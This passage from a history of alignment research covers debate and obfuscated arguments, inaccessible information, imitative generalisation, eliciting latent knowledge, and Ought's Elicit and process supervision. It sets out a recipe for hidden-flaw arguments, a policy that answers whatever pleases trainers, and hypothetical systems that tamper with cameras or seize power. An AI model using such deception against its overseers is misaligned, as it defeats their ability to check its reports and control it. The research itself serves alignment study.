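By August 2020 the team was looking for people who could beat its debate rules. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for volunteers who were good at physics and deception, and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. The judges came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had five minutes for the final round. To qualify, they had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. At the time, Barnes thought that a practised honest debater who understood the answer should win.

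### How to build an argument with a hidden flaw

An early warning had come in 2019, in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes played both sides. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from each pipe, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued that the water would squirt farther from one pipe, based on Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step. Under the rules at the time, an argument stood unless the opponent could point out a flaw in it.

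In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often deliberately create what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate, although both know that the conclusion is false. In their recipe, the debater starts with the false answer they have to defend and looks for a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then asserts the subclaim, asserts that it implies the answer, and defends both assertions in the same way.

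Formal logic shows why this works. Let F be the false conclusion and A a statement that has a 50 percent chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F

If A is false, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true, because in formal logic an implication with a false premise counts as true. If A is true, claim 2 is the false one. Exactly one of the two is wrong, and neither debater knows which. To defend A, the dishonest debater picks another even-odds statement, B, and claims:

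- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

If A is true, both of these claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. Applying the same step to A ⇒ F gives four claims, one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims without adding a false one. After ten rounds, 1,023 of the 1,024 claims are true, and picking one at random has less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding the error.

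Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes, which are extremely hard to find. Asked whether it has any prime factors, the honest debater cites a test that shows it does, along with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be wrong, but an honest debater who always knew which one to challenge could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range. The honest debater can reply that there is a mistake but it is too hard to find, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof.

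Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause real trouble. The two arguments look very different, and an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that mistakes in a proof of this kind are much easier to find than prime factors. The opponent's failure to point to a mistake would then be strong evidence for the proof, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would mean little. A judge could also check a short proof from beginning to end. The example shows that an argument can contain a hidden flaw, but not that such an argument would be hard to distinguish from an honest one.

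The physics problems were more worrying because, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. They published argument trees for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Nothing at the early branches showed which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without going through every node.

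### Why honest and dishonest arguments look alike

Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a long, complicated chain of steps. One debater says that it is very unlikely to contain a flaw, and the other says that it probably contains one but cannot say where. Checking individual steps gives the judge little help, because nearly all of them are correct even in an obfuscated argument, while all of them are correct in an honest one.

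If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 100 steps at random finds the mistake 1 percent of the time. A debate that repeatedly halves the argument reaches a single step in about 14 choices. A debater who knows where the flaw is will reach it every time, but one who has to guess will reach it about once in 10,000 debates. Debate is efficient because the debaters know where the errors are, and an obfuscated argument prevents them from knowing.

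Asking for probabilities does not help much. Barnes and Christiano drew some honest argument trees for comparison, and these already had around 30 nodes with less than half of each tree filled in. The largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between about 100 percent and 96 percent. If 30 independent steps each have a 96 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

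0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.29

If each step is 99.9 percent likely to be true, the whole argument is about 97 percent likely. So a disagreement that looks trivial at any one step decides whether the argument is solid or probably false. For the argument to be 90 percent likely, each step would have to be about 99.65 percent likely, and a layperson judging an unfamiliar physics claim can hardly be that sure.

Telling judges to distrust long arguments in which everything depends on every step would not solve the problem, because honest arguments often have that form too. Requiring debaters to give the reasons that actually convinced them would not work either. An expert may have reached the answer through an intuition formed over hundreds of problems, and still has to construct a separate argument that a layperson can follow. One reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's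 argument looks suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the expert's reason might be only that one way of setting up a problem feels cleaner than another, which is hard to defend step by step.

Changing the burden of proof does not solve the problem of hidden errors. If an argument stands until somebody finds its flaw, obfuscated arguments win. But if debaters can defeat an argument just by alleging a hidden flaw, a dishonest debater can defeat any long argument, however sound. Calling such debates a draw would also be a problem. Barnes told Filan that she was as worried about a dishonest debater forcing draws as about one winning, because a method that always ends in a draw gives no useful training signal.

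### What this did to the hopes for large trees

Before this work, Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate and amplification could verify anything a model knew, as long as a human-understandable argument for it existed, even one far too large to write out. They knew that real debaters would have limited computing power, but they had expected models to represent problems in clever ways that would let them find the decisive part of a huge argument and spell out only that part for the judge. They now called this hope overly optimistic.

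They came to think that people can trust an argument only when random checking would expose a flaw. A short enough argument qualifies because a checker can go through all of it. So does an argument whose conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong. If it takes 500 bad steps out of 10,000 to overturn the conclusion, 100 random checks will find at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time. Arguments too large for an unaided person to check may still qualify, since a model trained to imitate a human checker can read far more than a person can. But these arguments "may still have to be small relative to the computation used during training".

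If debaters are limited to polynomial time, the problems whose answers a judge can trust shrink from the complexity classes PSPACE or NEXP to MA. In MA, one party writes out a complete proof of manageable length, and a checker that may use random numbers verifies it. Barnes later told Filan that the team was not sure it had all of the supporting proofs right. When a reader proposed that debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's, she said this was close to how she imagined running debate in practice. This approach works only when the debaters can write down the whole argument.

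A model could check the 1.4 million nodes of the ten-level transit tree one by one. With thirty levels, the tree would have about 1.5 quintillion nodes, too many to ever go through, and amplification was supposed to make even trees of that size usable.

Barnes explained in a comment under *Debate update* that the problem carries over to amplification, where the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model does not know how to answer. People cannot always tell a tree that uses such a decomposition and gives the wrong answer from a good tree that gives the right one, unless they unpack the whole tree. Suppose a person asks whether RSA-2048 is prime and splits the question into a billion smaller ones, each asking whether there is a factor in some narrow range. A model that knows nothing about the factors can say "no" every time and be wrong in only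 one or two cases, so its accuracy would look almost perfect. The person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime, and the next model learns to give that answer.

How often this would happen probably depends on how the model is trained. If it imitates the way a well-meaning person splits questions, nobody is searching for misleading decompositions, so they would arise mainly by accident. They are more likely in the reward-based version that Christiano usually pictured, because it rewards whatever looks good to the overseer. Barnes planned a longer post on the consequences for amplification, but a reader who later looked for it could not find it, and asked whether obfuscated arguments were the main reason that interest in iterated amplification had declined.

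### How strong the evidence was

Years before Barnes and Christiano's work, Irving and others had pointed out that the best play in a debate might require more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could frequently produce such cases, in a form that seemed hard to tell from honest play. This suggested that there might be a general dishonest strategy. They wrote that it might be "an important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate", but they did not claim that they had discovered a new theoretical obstacle or that debate or amplification was impossible.

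The team's evidence was a handful of worked examples. They gave no figure for how often honest debaters won under the final rules, and they had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments. Barnes told Filan that the team had "eyeballed" the arguments and become convinced enough to move on, but had not established the result in a way that others should necessarily believe. She wanted somebody to test it properly, though she warned that a failure to reproduce it with people might prove little, because people do not normally think in obfuscated arguments, while models trained to win debates could become very good at them.

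Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) put the finding more strongly in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, where they wrote that obfuscation had emerged naturally in these experiments and was a likely result of training in some settings. The debate about the two pipes supports the claim that obfuscation can emerge without anyone planning it. But the experiments involved no training, so they give much less reason to expect it from training.

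It is also unclear how many real questions allow such arguments. The error has to be spread so evenly over the steps that no feasible amount of work reveals where it is. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a theoretical post from 2024, suspected that this is often hard to arrange outside cases such as prime factors, and that most lies would soon contradict themselves. A reply agreed that factoring is unusual, because the gap between knowing nothing and finding a factor is so wide. Weaker cases, in which more work steadily improves the answer, may be common, but giving the honest side extra computing time could resolve them.

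Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. One was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, an approach that prover-estimator debate later took. The other was to find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without having to argue for each case, and they were considering an idea called learning the prior for this. They thought machine learning experiments or theory would probably be a better way to investigate these questions than more experiments with people.

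## From amplification to eliciting latent knowledge, 2020 to 2026

In December 2020, Christiano and Barnes reported that hidden errors limited how large a tree of questions people could trust. Christiano had described a different limit that June. Models learn some things from data that nobody has reasoned out step by step, and he suspected that splitting questions into smaller ones would never recover all of this knowledge. To reach it, he moved from iterated amplification to a proposal called imitative generalisation, and then to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what its trainers would believe.

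### Knowledge that trainers cannot check

Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. Its trainers can compare each prediction with what she actually says. To predict well, the model may have built a detailed picture of Alice's thoughts, but if the trainers ask it "What is Alice thinking?", they have no way to check the answer. Christiano called this kind of knowledge inaccessible information.

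Under his definition, information can be accessible in two ways. People may be able to check it directly using other accessible information, even if they can do so only once during training. Or they may get it by transfer, when the simplest model that answers the checkable questions also answers some others correctly. For example, a model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month, perhaps because it simulates the physics. Accessible information is the smallest set closed under checking and transfer, and all other information is inaccessible.

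Christiano thought transfer was unreliable. He did not know whether long-range predictions would count as accessible, and he thought Alice's thoughts probably would not. A model must represent her thoughts to predict her speech, but it does not need the ability to describe them to anyone, so the simplest model would lack that ability. A reader added that correct transfer is not much use to trainers who cannot tell it from incorrect transfer. Christiano's definition counts only transfer that gives true answers, but it includes no way to test whether the answers are true.

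Much human expertise is like this. An experienced programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain, but have no argument for it except that similar hunches have usually been right. Christiano worried more about this kind of knowledge than about scientific theories, which are usually simple enough to state and examine.

### Honest answers and answers that please the trainer

Trainers could try rewarding the model for plausible and consistent answers to the questions they cannot check. Let M be a model that reports only accessible facts, and let M* be a model that uses the same knowledge to say honestly what is going on in Alice's head. Training can easily separate these two, because M does not produce believable accounts of Alice's thoughts. But a third policy, which Christiano labelled BAD, does produce them. When it receives a question, it works out which answer will make its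 trainer happiest. If L(x, y) is the penalty for giving answer y to question x, then

BAD(x) = the answer y with the lowest predicted L(x, y)

The trainers compute the penalty themselves, so it is accessible by definition, and a model that predicts accessible facts well can also predict the penalty.

If trainers mark ten of 1,000 training questions incorrectly, the honest model loses points on those ten. A version of BAD that can predict the trainers' answers well gives those answers and loses none. If the trainers make no mistakes, the two models score the same. BAD may also be simpler, since it only has to replace one question with another, while M* needs a new mechanism to put its knowledge into words.

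A weak model would predict its trainers poorly, so honesty might do better early on. Christiano expected this advantage to disappear by the time models reached human level. Some readers hoped that honesty would still take less computation, because BAD has to work out the truth and then also decide what to say. One of them replied that an honest model has to make a similar decision, since many true statements could answer a question and choosing a relevant and helpful one also requires a model of what the listener wants. These arguments establish only that trainers who look at nothing but the answers may be unable to prevent BAD, not that training would produce it.

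### What a tree of questions cannot supply

In an interview published in December 2021, Christiano explained to Filan why amplification does not solve this. People can't find the height of the Eiffel Tower by breaking the question into easier ones and thinking about them, because somebody has to go and look. A model that has read about the tower holds the answer in its weights. It was put there by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights little by little to reduce its errors. A very large group of people could find the height by reading all the training data. But amplification requires the trained model to be able to do each piece of the work, and a model that remembers the height may be unable to repeat the process that produced that memory.

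The tower's height is a harmless case because anyone can look it up. In the difficult cases, people cannot check the answer, and the model's grounds for it are spread across more examples than anyone could review.

Christiano thought this would become a safety problem if people cared about inaccessible facts, those facts gave a competitive advantage, and some AI systems could use them in pursuit of other goals. To illustrate the competitive advantage, he imagined a company that makes every decision by running experiments on things it can easily measure. The company would use up whatever it could not measure, so its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and its research would stall. People who could ask their AI systems only about accessible facts might lose out to unaligned systems in the same way. He also thought that people need access to one particular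 quantity to pursue human flourishing, while a dangerous system needs only some long-term goal that it can pursue with what it knows.

He therefore did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a scalable solution on its own. He expected that some knowledge would never appear in the amplified system's answers and so would never reach the distilled model. Yet in the same essay he called iterated amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up", and he saw large advantages in starting to scale something. Amplification addressed more obvious gaps between people and their models, such as differences in speed, size and experience, and he knew of no approach that did better on inaccessible information. When a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic, he said he had not and was trying to identify the hard cases for amplification, which he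 suspected would be hard for every other method too. He also saw a significant chance that the eventual solution would look completely different and make most of the details of amplification obsolete.

A reviewer of the essay thought safety and performance probably trade off against each other, so any method for reaching inaccessible information would either expose the system to a new kind of attack or reduce performance elsewhere. Christiano's programme depended on this being wrong, because he wanted aligned systems that could keep up with unaligned ones.

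### Imitative generalisation

Christiano next proposed finding out what a person would need to be told to predict the data as well as the model does. He first called this learning the prior. A prior is a set of beliefs about what is likely before any data come in, and he thought neural networks start with the wrong one. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says he wanted to "give our original system the right prior", though many details still needed working out. Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained it under its later name, imitative generalisation.

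Her example is a system that identifies breeds of dog. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs it has to label are on grass. An ordinary network may learn that a husky is whatever appears above a lot of white pixels, since that rule fits the labelled photographs perfectly. A person would find it much more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

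Imitative generalisation searches for a set of written instructions, z, that a person could use to label the photographs. It chooses the instructions with the highest score:

z* = argmax_z [ log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z) ]

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person following them would assign to the correct label y for photograph x, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs. People can't judge every candidate set of instructions by hand, so one model learns to predict how plausible people would find the instructions, and another learns to predict how people would label photographs. People then use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and a further model trains on those labels. Because people extend the instructions to the new photographs, this last model trains on the same kind of photograph that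 it will have to label, and never has to extend a rule to unfamiliar cases itself.

Suppose people give the description of the wolf-like dog a prior probability of 1 in 100, and the rule about white pixels 1 in 10,000. The description then starts with a lead of log 100, or about 4.6. If people who use the pixel rule put 99 percent on each correct label, and people who use the description put only 90 percent, each photograph reduces that lead by log(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095, and the pixel rule is ahead after 49 photographs. People's prior judgement therefore decides between the two only when both fit the labelled photographs about equally well.

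The same method could in principle recover the height of the Eiffel Tower. Speaking to Filan, Christiano described the instructions as a large reference manual. People would take its contents as given and use them to do the network's own training task, such as predicting the next word of a web page. Training would adjust the manual until their predictions were as good as possible, so it would end up containing the tower's height and many other facts that no tree of questions could produce. Nobody could read such a manual alone, so the scheme would still need amplification, with teams of people and models consulting the manual on the user's behalf.

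### Why a manual is not enough

Written text is a poor way to store what a network knows. Christiano told Filan that the approach is "completely screwed" if the manual consists of text. A network with a billion weights may represent a simulation that takes a billion numbers to describe, and searching through texts of that length is far harder than training the network. Many things a network learns are also more like skills than facts. An image classifier may have learned that a certain kind of curve often belongs to a book. Someone could write that down, but describing thousands of such correlations would take an enormous text.

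Barnes suggested that the manual could be a neural network with written notes. The notes might describe neuron 327 as a detector for dogs' ears and the last neuron as a detector for huskies. Training could adjust the network and the notes together, and parts such as edge detection could stay unexplained. But the notes have to be true. Calling the snow detector a husky detector would fit the labelled photographs just as well as the correct description, so somebody has to notice that the supposed husky detector fires without input from the detectors for ears, tail and coat. It is unclear whether people could make such a judgement about a network that models protein folding.

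Christiano found a further difficulty, which follows from the scoring rule. Imagine that the best manual describes the world only as atoms, and that it predicts a video by simulating them and reading off the image. Someone who wants to know whether the people in the video are safe also needs a statement, t, about which arrangements of atoms are people. Adding t to the manual does not improve the predictions, so the sum in the formula stays the same. But a longer set of claims can never be more probable than a shorter one that it includes:

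log P(z and t) ≤ log P(z)

Including t therefore does not improve a manual's score in the search, and may lower it. The person ends up with a manual that predicts the video perfectly but does not help them understand it.

Christiano decided the story was inconsistent as told, because a computer cannot run a complete atom-by-atom simulation of a world that contains the computer. But he thought the same problem would arise in any model whose concepts were simpler than human ones, or just alien to humans.

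### One plausible failure is enough

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit for theoretical work on alignment. That March he described the method behind his successive proposals. He would think of a training algorithm, then try to tell a plausible story in which it produced an AI system that deliberately deceived people and resisted correction, or in which the algorithm could not compete with unsafe methods. If he could tell such a story, he rejected or changed the algorithm. Even an unlikely story counted if it was consistent with itself and with what he knew about the world.

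In his story about iterated amplification, an AI system watches many videos, and gradient descent tries out many possible models of physics until it finds a good one. That model predicts what cameras will show and what happens out of their sight, such as which programs a computer is running. Finding the model takes far more computation than the system can do when it answers a question, and the search produces too many intermediate results to store in the system's weights, so the search cannot be divided among assistants. People who refuse to rely on the model lose to competitors who do. But if they rely on it, the system may find a plan in which events out of sight lead to someone taking over the cameras and making them show pleasant but false scenes, and amplification gives the overseer no way to find out.

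An engineer would ordinarily ask how often this happens and how large a model has to be before it does. Christiano did not need those figures to move on, because he feared that a method that worked on human-level systems might stop working soon afterwards and leave no time to develop another. He could also test a proposal faster on paper than by experiment, and simple cases made the failures easier to understand.

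Many people told him that his task was impossible, since any algorithm must fail under some conditions. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. He also thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted others to do empirical work at the same time. He told Filan that after years of mostly writing code, he now spent his days staring at whiteboards.

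A verdict reached by this method means that Christiano could describe a world in which iterated amplification fails and preferred to look for something that would work in that world too. It is little evidence of how well iterated amplification would perform on a real system.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC published its first major report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in December 2021. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, but to predict it,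 the part of the system that makes predictions must in some sense have represented the tampering.

More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than a powerful system could learn to fool them. They wanted to ask the system whether the diamond was still there. They would attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor, and it could draw on the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they were sure what had happened, and hope it stayed honest in complicated ones.

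To show how this could go wrong, the report assumes that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probability depends on certain others. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". An honest reporter finds the diamond among the points in space and gives the matching value from the human's net. The report calls this the direct translator.

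The human simulator instead takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude. If a thief has left a convincing fake on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. In training, people understand every case, so the two give the same answers. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes. The human simulator is a more precise version of the policy Christiano had called BAD.

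### Amplification that works perfectly and still fails

Christiano and colleagues presented their research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a case that defeats it. After simple training on easy questions had failed, the builder had one person operate the vault and try to fool another. The operator knows how the vault was tampered with, so they can label the case correctly even when an observer would be fooled. The breaker answered with a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. It detects every trick a human operator can devise but misses an attack based on physics no human understands.

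The builder then proposed amplification. AI assistants would help people run experiments, weigh arguments and learn new concepts, so that human understanding kept pace with the predictor. The report names debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling as ways to train such assistants safely. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that these methods had many potential problems and might not work, but assumed for the sake of argument that they worked as well as anyone could hope.

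The breaker could still reply that gradient descent may find knowledge using less compute than any process resembling science. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, with a model that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. Training the second model could take far more compute. With only about as much compute as the original predictor needed, the assistants might never discover what it has learned. A reporter that reasons as well as possible with the best concepts people can reach would then pass every test and still miss the tampering.

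The builder replied with imitative generalisation, which uses gradient descent to find the manual directly. But the best manual may leave out concepts such as "diamond" and "robber", the same problem that Christiano had already found with atoms. Christiano and colleagues called this ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things somebody uses to describe the world.

More informative training data had not separated the two reporters, so the builder tried penalising features that a human simulator was likely to have.

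| What training penalises | Why this might favour honesty | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simulating a person requires a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complex still |
| Computation time | The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | Reasoning like a human may have a fixed cost, while translation gets slower as predictors grow |
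| Reliance on late steps in the prediction | The theft comes before the final video | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear that the theft will happen |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits only one predictor | A simulator can check which predictor it has and talk nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistency between cases | Separate false answers may contradict one another | A model may learn to keep its false answers consistent |

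None of these penalties worked in every case, but some of the counterexamples were weaker than others. A penalty on computation time fails only if a human simulator can answer the training questions with little computation, and Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of questions would make answering honestly faster. They thought several of their techniques could already handle the simplest version of the problem. Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

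### Whether Christiano abandoned iterated amplification

In 2021, before the ELK report came out, a newcomer reading Christiano's online sequence asked whether anyone was still pursuing iterated amplification. Christiano answered that it remained a plausible algorithm for training superhuman systems, but that nobody had fully worked it out and every existing version was unsatisfactory in some way. He gave two reasons for having moved on. Inaccessible information limits what a system trained this way can do, and because of obfuscated arguments, the size of a usable tree seemed to depend on how capable the models are. He had discussed some of these issues before 2018 but had not known whether they would require small adjustments or fundamental changes.

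He did not mention Ought's experiments. He considered imitative generalisation "pretty contiguous" with iterated amplification rather than a new paradigm, since it rests on very similar assumptions and HCH limits its abilities in basically the same way. He described both as training strategies, and said the paradigm was the method of proposing a strategy and then finding a case where it fails. He contrasted this with research that accepts methods which might eventually break down, on the grounds that AI will probably have changed the world by then. He thought that was reasonable for other people but was not willing to rely on it in his own work.

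The ELK report supports this account, because its plan for a complete solution still contains amplification. In its example, an AI system learns to bake delicious cakes, which people score out of ten. Once it is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everybody to award tens forever. To avoid this, Christiano and colleagues would search for instructions that let an amplified human, a person with AI assistants, bake equally good cakes. A solution to ELK would translate any parts of those instructions that people could not understand. The amplified human would then score possible futures by whether people stayed safe and kept their options open, and a new system would train on the scores. Christiano and colleagues thought most of the difficulty lay in the translation. According to the report, ARC chose its focus because Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification,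 and thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if those methods worked.

He was still thinking in these terms a year later. In a December 2022 discussion, he listed iterated amplification among the safety measures whose chances of success he wanted to talk about. He described a setup in which supervising models help people evaluate the plans of another model trained on the same data, and said his own work dealt with cases where the planning model has knowledge that the supervising models do not use in their answers.

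"Continuation" is therefore the better word for the ideas. Christiano kept the goal of a competitive and safe training method, with amplification as a component, but he stopped expecting the 2018 loop to be the whole solution and gave up the experimental work of building and scaling it. He turned to ELK because he thought it was the harder part, and a researcher who assumes that amplification works has no reason to spend time improving it. For anyone who had hoped to see iterated amplification become a working system, the effect was much the same as if he had abandoned it.

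The report itself allows that someone else could do that development. It describes two views on which alignment might go well without a worst-case solution. On the first, ordinary training on easy questions produces honest answers to hard ones. On the second, developers use methods that divide tasks into pieces people can understand, but only on systems too weak for ELK to matter, and those systems then help find a better method. Christiano's objections to amplification mostly don't apply to this more modest use of it.

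### The Alignment Research Center after the report

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder and offered prizes for new ideas. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explained that every remaining counterexample depended on a mismatch between the predictor's Bayes net and the human's, even when AI assistants could help people improve their own. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the report, had likewise identified the core difficulty as learning to map an AI system's model of the world onto a human's.

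Some entrants proposed to detect human simulators by testing whether a reporter was useful for predicting what people would say. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to all such proposals. A human simulator's internal workings could be scrambled so that it still gives human-like answers but doesn't help with the tests. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly, a simulator can include this scrambling and still be simpler and faster than an honest translator. The tests would then not show which reporter the training had produced.

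ARC's own research moved towards explaining why a model gives the answers it does. Christiano had described an early version of this approach to Filan. People expect a bark to make a dog's presence more likely, and they can check that a reporter's answers fit this pattern, but a human simulator's answers fit it too. Christiano therefore wanted to look inside the network for the reason the pattern holds, and to prefer reporters for which that reason is simple, in the extreme case a single weight. By the end of 2022, ARC was working on formal ways to explain a network's behaviour and on using them to detect anomalies. If the usual explanation for a diamond appearing on camera does not apply in a new case, something may have interfered with the camera, even if nobody can say what.

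The same kind of explanation might also help estimate the risk of very rare failures. Christiano gave Filan the example of a system that behaves well except that in one out of every quadrillion decisions it starts trying to kill everybody. A million random tests would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of catching it. Someone who understood how the network produces its decisions might be able to estimate the danger without seeing a failure. This work still faced basic difficulties in May 2025, when David Matolcsi posted *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Low Probability Estimation*.

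Other groups took up ELK in a more practical form. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from the open research organisation EleutherAI, introduces a project that starts from the observation that researchers who want to know what a model believes usually just ask it. The project studies existing networks and does not require a method to work in every imaginable case. Christiano and colleagues had considered such work closely related to their own. If a single neuron recorded whether the diamond was in the room, people could simply read it. But Christiano's group expected harder cases, in which a familiar concept corresponds to something very complicated inside the network and an interpreter could easily invent the structure that people hope to find.

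The people who had worked on amplification and debate went on to different work. Barnes joined ARC to build a team that tested whether new models had dangerous abilities, and at the end of 2023 the team became a separate organisation, METR. Measuring what a model can do is a different problem from training it to be honest. Xu stayed at ARC and worked on estimating the risk of rare failures. In April 2024 the US government appointed Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, which took him away from the daily work of ARC, which he had founded.

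Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either solving ELK or clearly understanding why it is hard. By mid-2025, ARC had a much more developed theory of what it means to explain a network's behaviour, but it had neither a training method that met the report's worst-case standard nor a proof that no such method exists.

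## How Ought became Elicit, and what came of supervising process

While Christiano moved from amplification to theory, Ought built a product on the idea of splitting up hard thinking. The product, Elicit, began in 2020 as software for forecasters and became a research assistant in 2021. Ought justified the work by pointing to process supervision, which means rewarding or checking the steps of reasoning and not only the result. Larger laboratories later tested that idea on a scale Ought could not afford, but they trained their reasoning models mainly on results.

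### From forecasts to literature reviews

Ought's experiments with people ended in 2019 without a clear result. In October 2020 Ought explained why it had turned to judgmental forecasting, in which people predict events that lack enough data for a statistical model. Many decisions depend on such forecasts. For example, a company considering spending $10 million on advertising wants to know its likely revenue with and without the ads.

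Ought also had an alignment reason for working on forecasting. It thought that models trained to imitate people would probably not become much better than people, and that reinforcement learning needs quick feedback, which long-range forecasts cannot supply. Forecasting therefore lacked the kind of training signal that iterated amplification was meant to provide, and Ought saw it as a place to practise delegating thinking to machines.

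The first version of Elicit left most of the reasoning to its users, who split up a question, wrote notes and entered probabilities for different ranges. The software drew the resulting distribution and showed what else those probabilities implied. Ought hoped that language models would later suggest subquestions and eventually whole decompositions for users to accept or reject. It also built Ergo, a programming library for combining people's forecasts with those of models. According to *2020 forecasting in review*, Ought used Ergo to win first place in a tournament to help El Paso County, Texas, plan its response to the coronavirus outbreak.

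Through this work, Ought's staff came to believe that forecasters often lacked good research more than forecasting software. Byun told Latent Space that the team decided at the start of 2021 to build a product, partly because published research has no direct effect until someone else uses it. Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (2022) explains that the team chose literature reviews because they have established methods, new research depends on knowing what is already known, and researchers wanted help with them more than with anything else. Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users in 2021 and about 10,000 by August 2022.

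Ought's switch to Elicit puzzled some people who followed alignment research. Around the end of 2021, one of them wrote online that Ought had won early support for testing Christiano's ideas and had then switched to a tool that seemed impressive but had little to do with alignment. A co-founder replied that Elicit was the natural continuation of the earlier experiments, with language models in place of human participants, and would test whether systems built from understandable subtasks could keep up with systems trained end to end. The co-founder added that better research tools would help people make good decisions about AI.

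The reply explains how Elicit could produce evidence about decomposition. But customers mostly want good answers, so a company that sells answers has a reason to drop decomposition whenever another method works better. In 2022, Ought acknowledged that it did not expect to avoid end-to-end training completely, but argued that even partly reducing it would make systems safer.

### The argument for supervising process

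Stuhlmüller and Byun made Ought's case in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* in April 2022. They pointed out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, even though nobody had launched one before, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Most machine learning systems can't be trusted on those grounds, because training adjusts every part to improve one overall score.

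Suppose a company wants an AI system to advise it on hiring and new products. It could train the system on the financial results of past decisions. Or it could give a manager AI tools for examining each proposal carefully, and train the system to recommend whatever the manager judges in advance to be sensible. In the second case, the manager's judgement provides the training signal, much as the overseer's does in iterated amplification. *Thoughts on process based supervision* notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who wrote about the idea in 2022, credited it mainly to Christiano, who also proposed iterated amplification.

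Stuhlmüller and Byun expected process supervision to help with tasks such as 30-year forecasts, for which nobody can collect enough results to train on. They also expected it to be safer, because it removes the incentive to manipulate the measure of success. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each action when the assistant proposes it, a later change in the users' preferences does not raise the rating, so training does not reward the assistant for causing it.

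The argument assumes that people can divide long tasks into short ones that make sense independently, which Ought's experiments had not settled. It also assumes that people can tell good steps from bad ones, but obfuscated arguments would usually get past such checks. Finally, it assumes that the steps people check are the ones that actually produce the answer.

Even if all this holds, developers have to choose the method over its rivals. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that one could "almost always do better through end-to-end training" on any single measure. A developer might start with parts that each have a clear role, then train them together to raise the overall score, after which the parts no longer perform those roles. Computer vision and language processing had already moved from structured systems to end-to-end training. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped to make process-based systems good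 enough that people could switch to them if advanced AI began to cause trouble.

### How Elicit looked for a placebo

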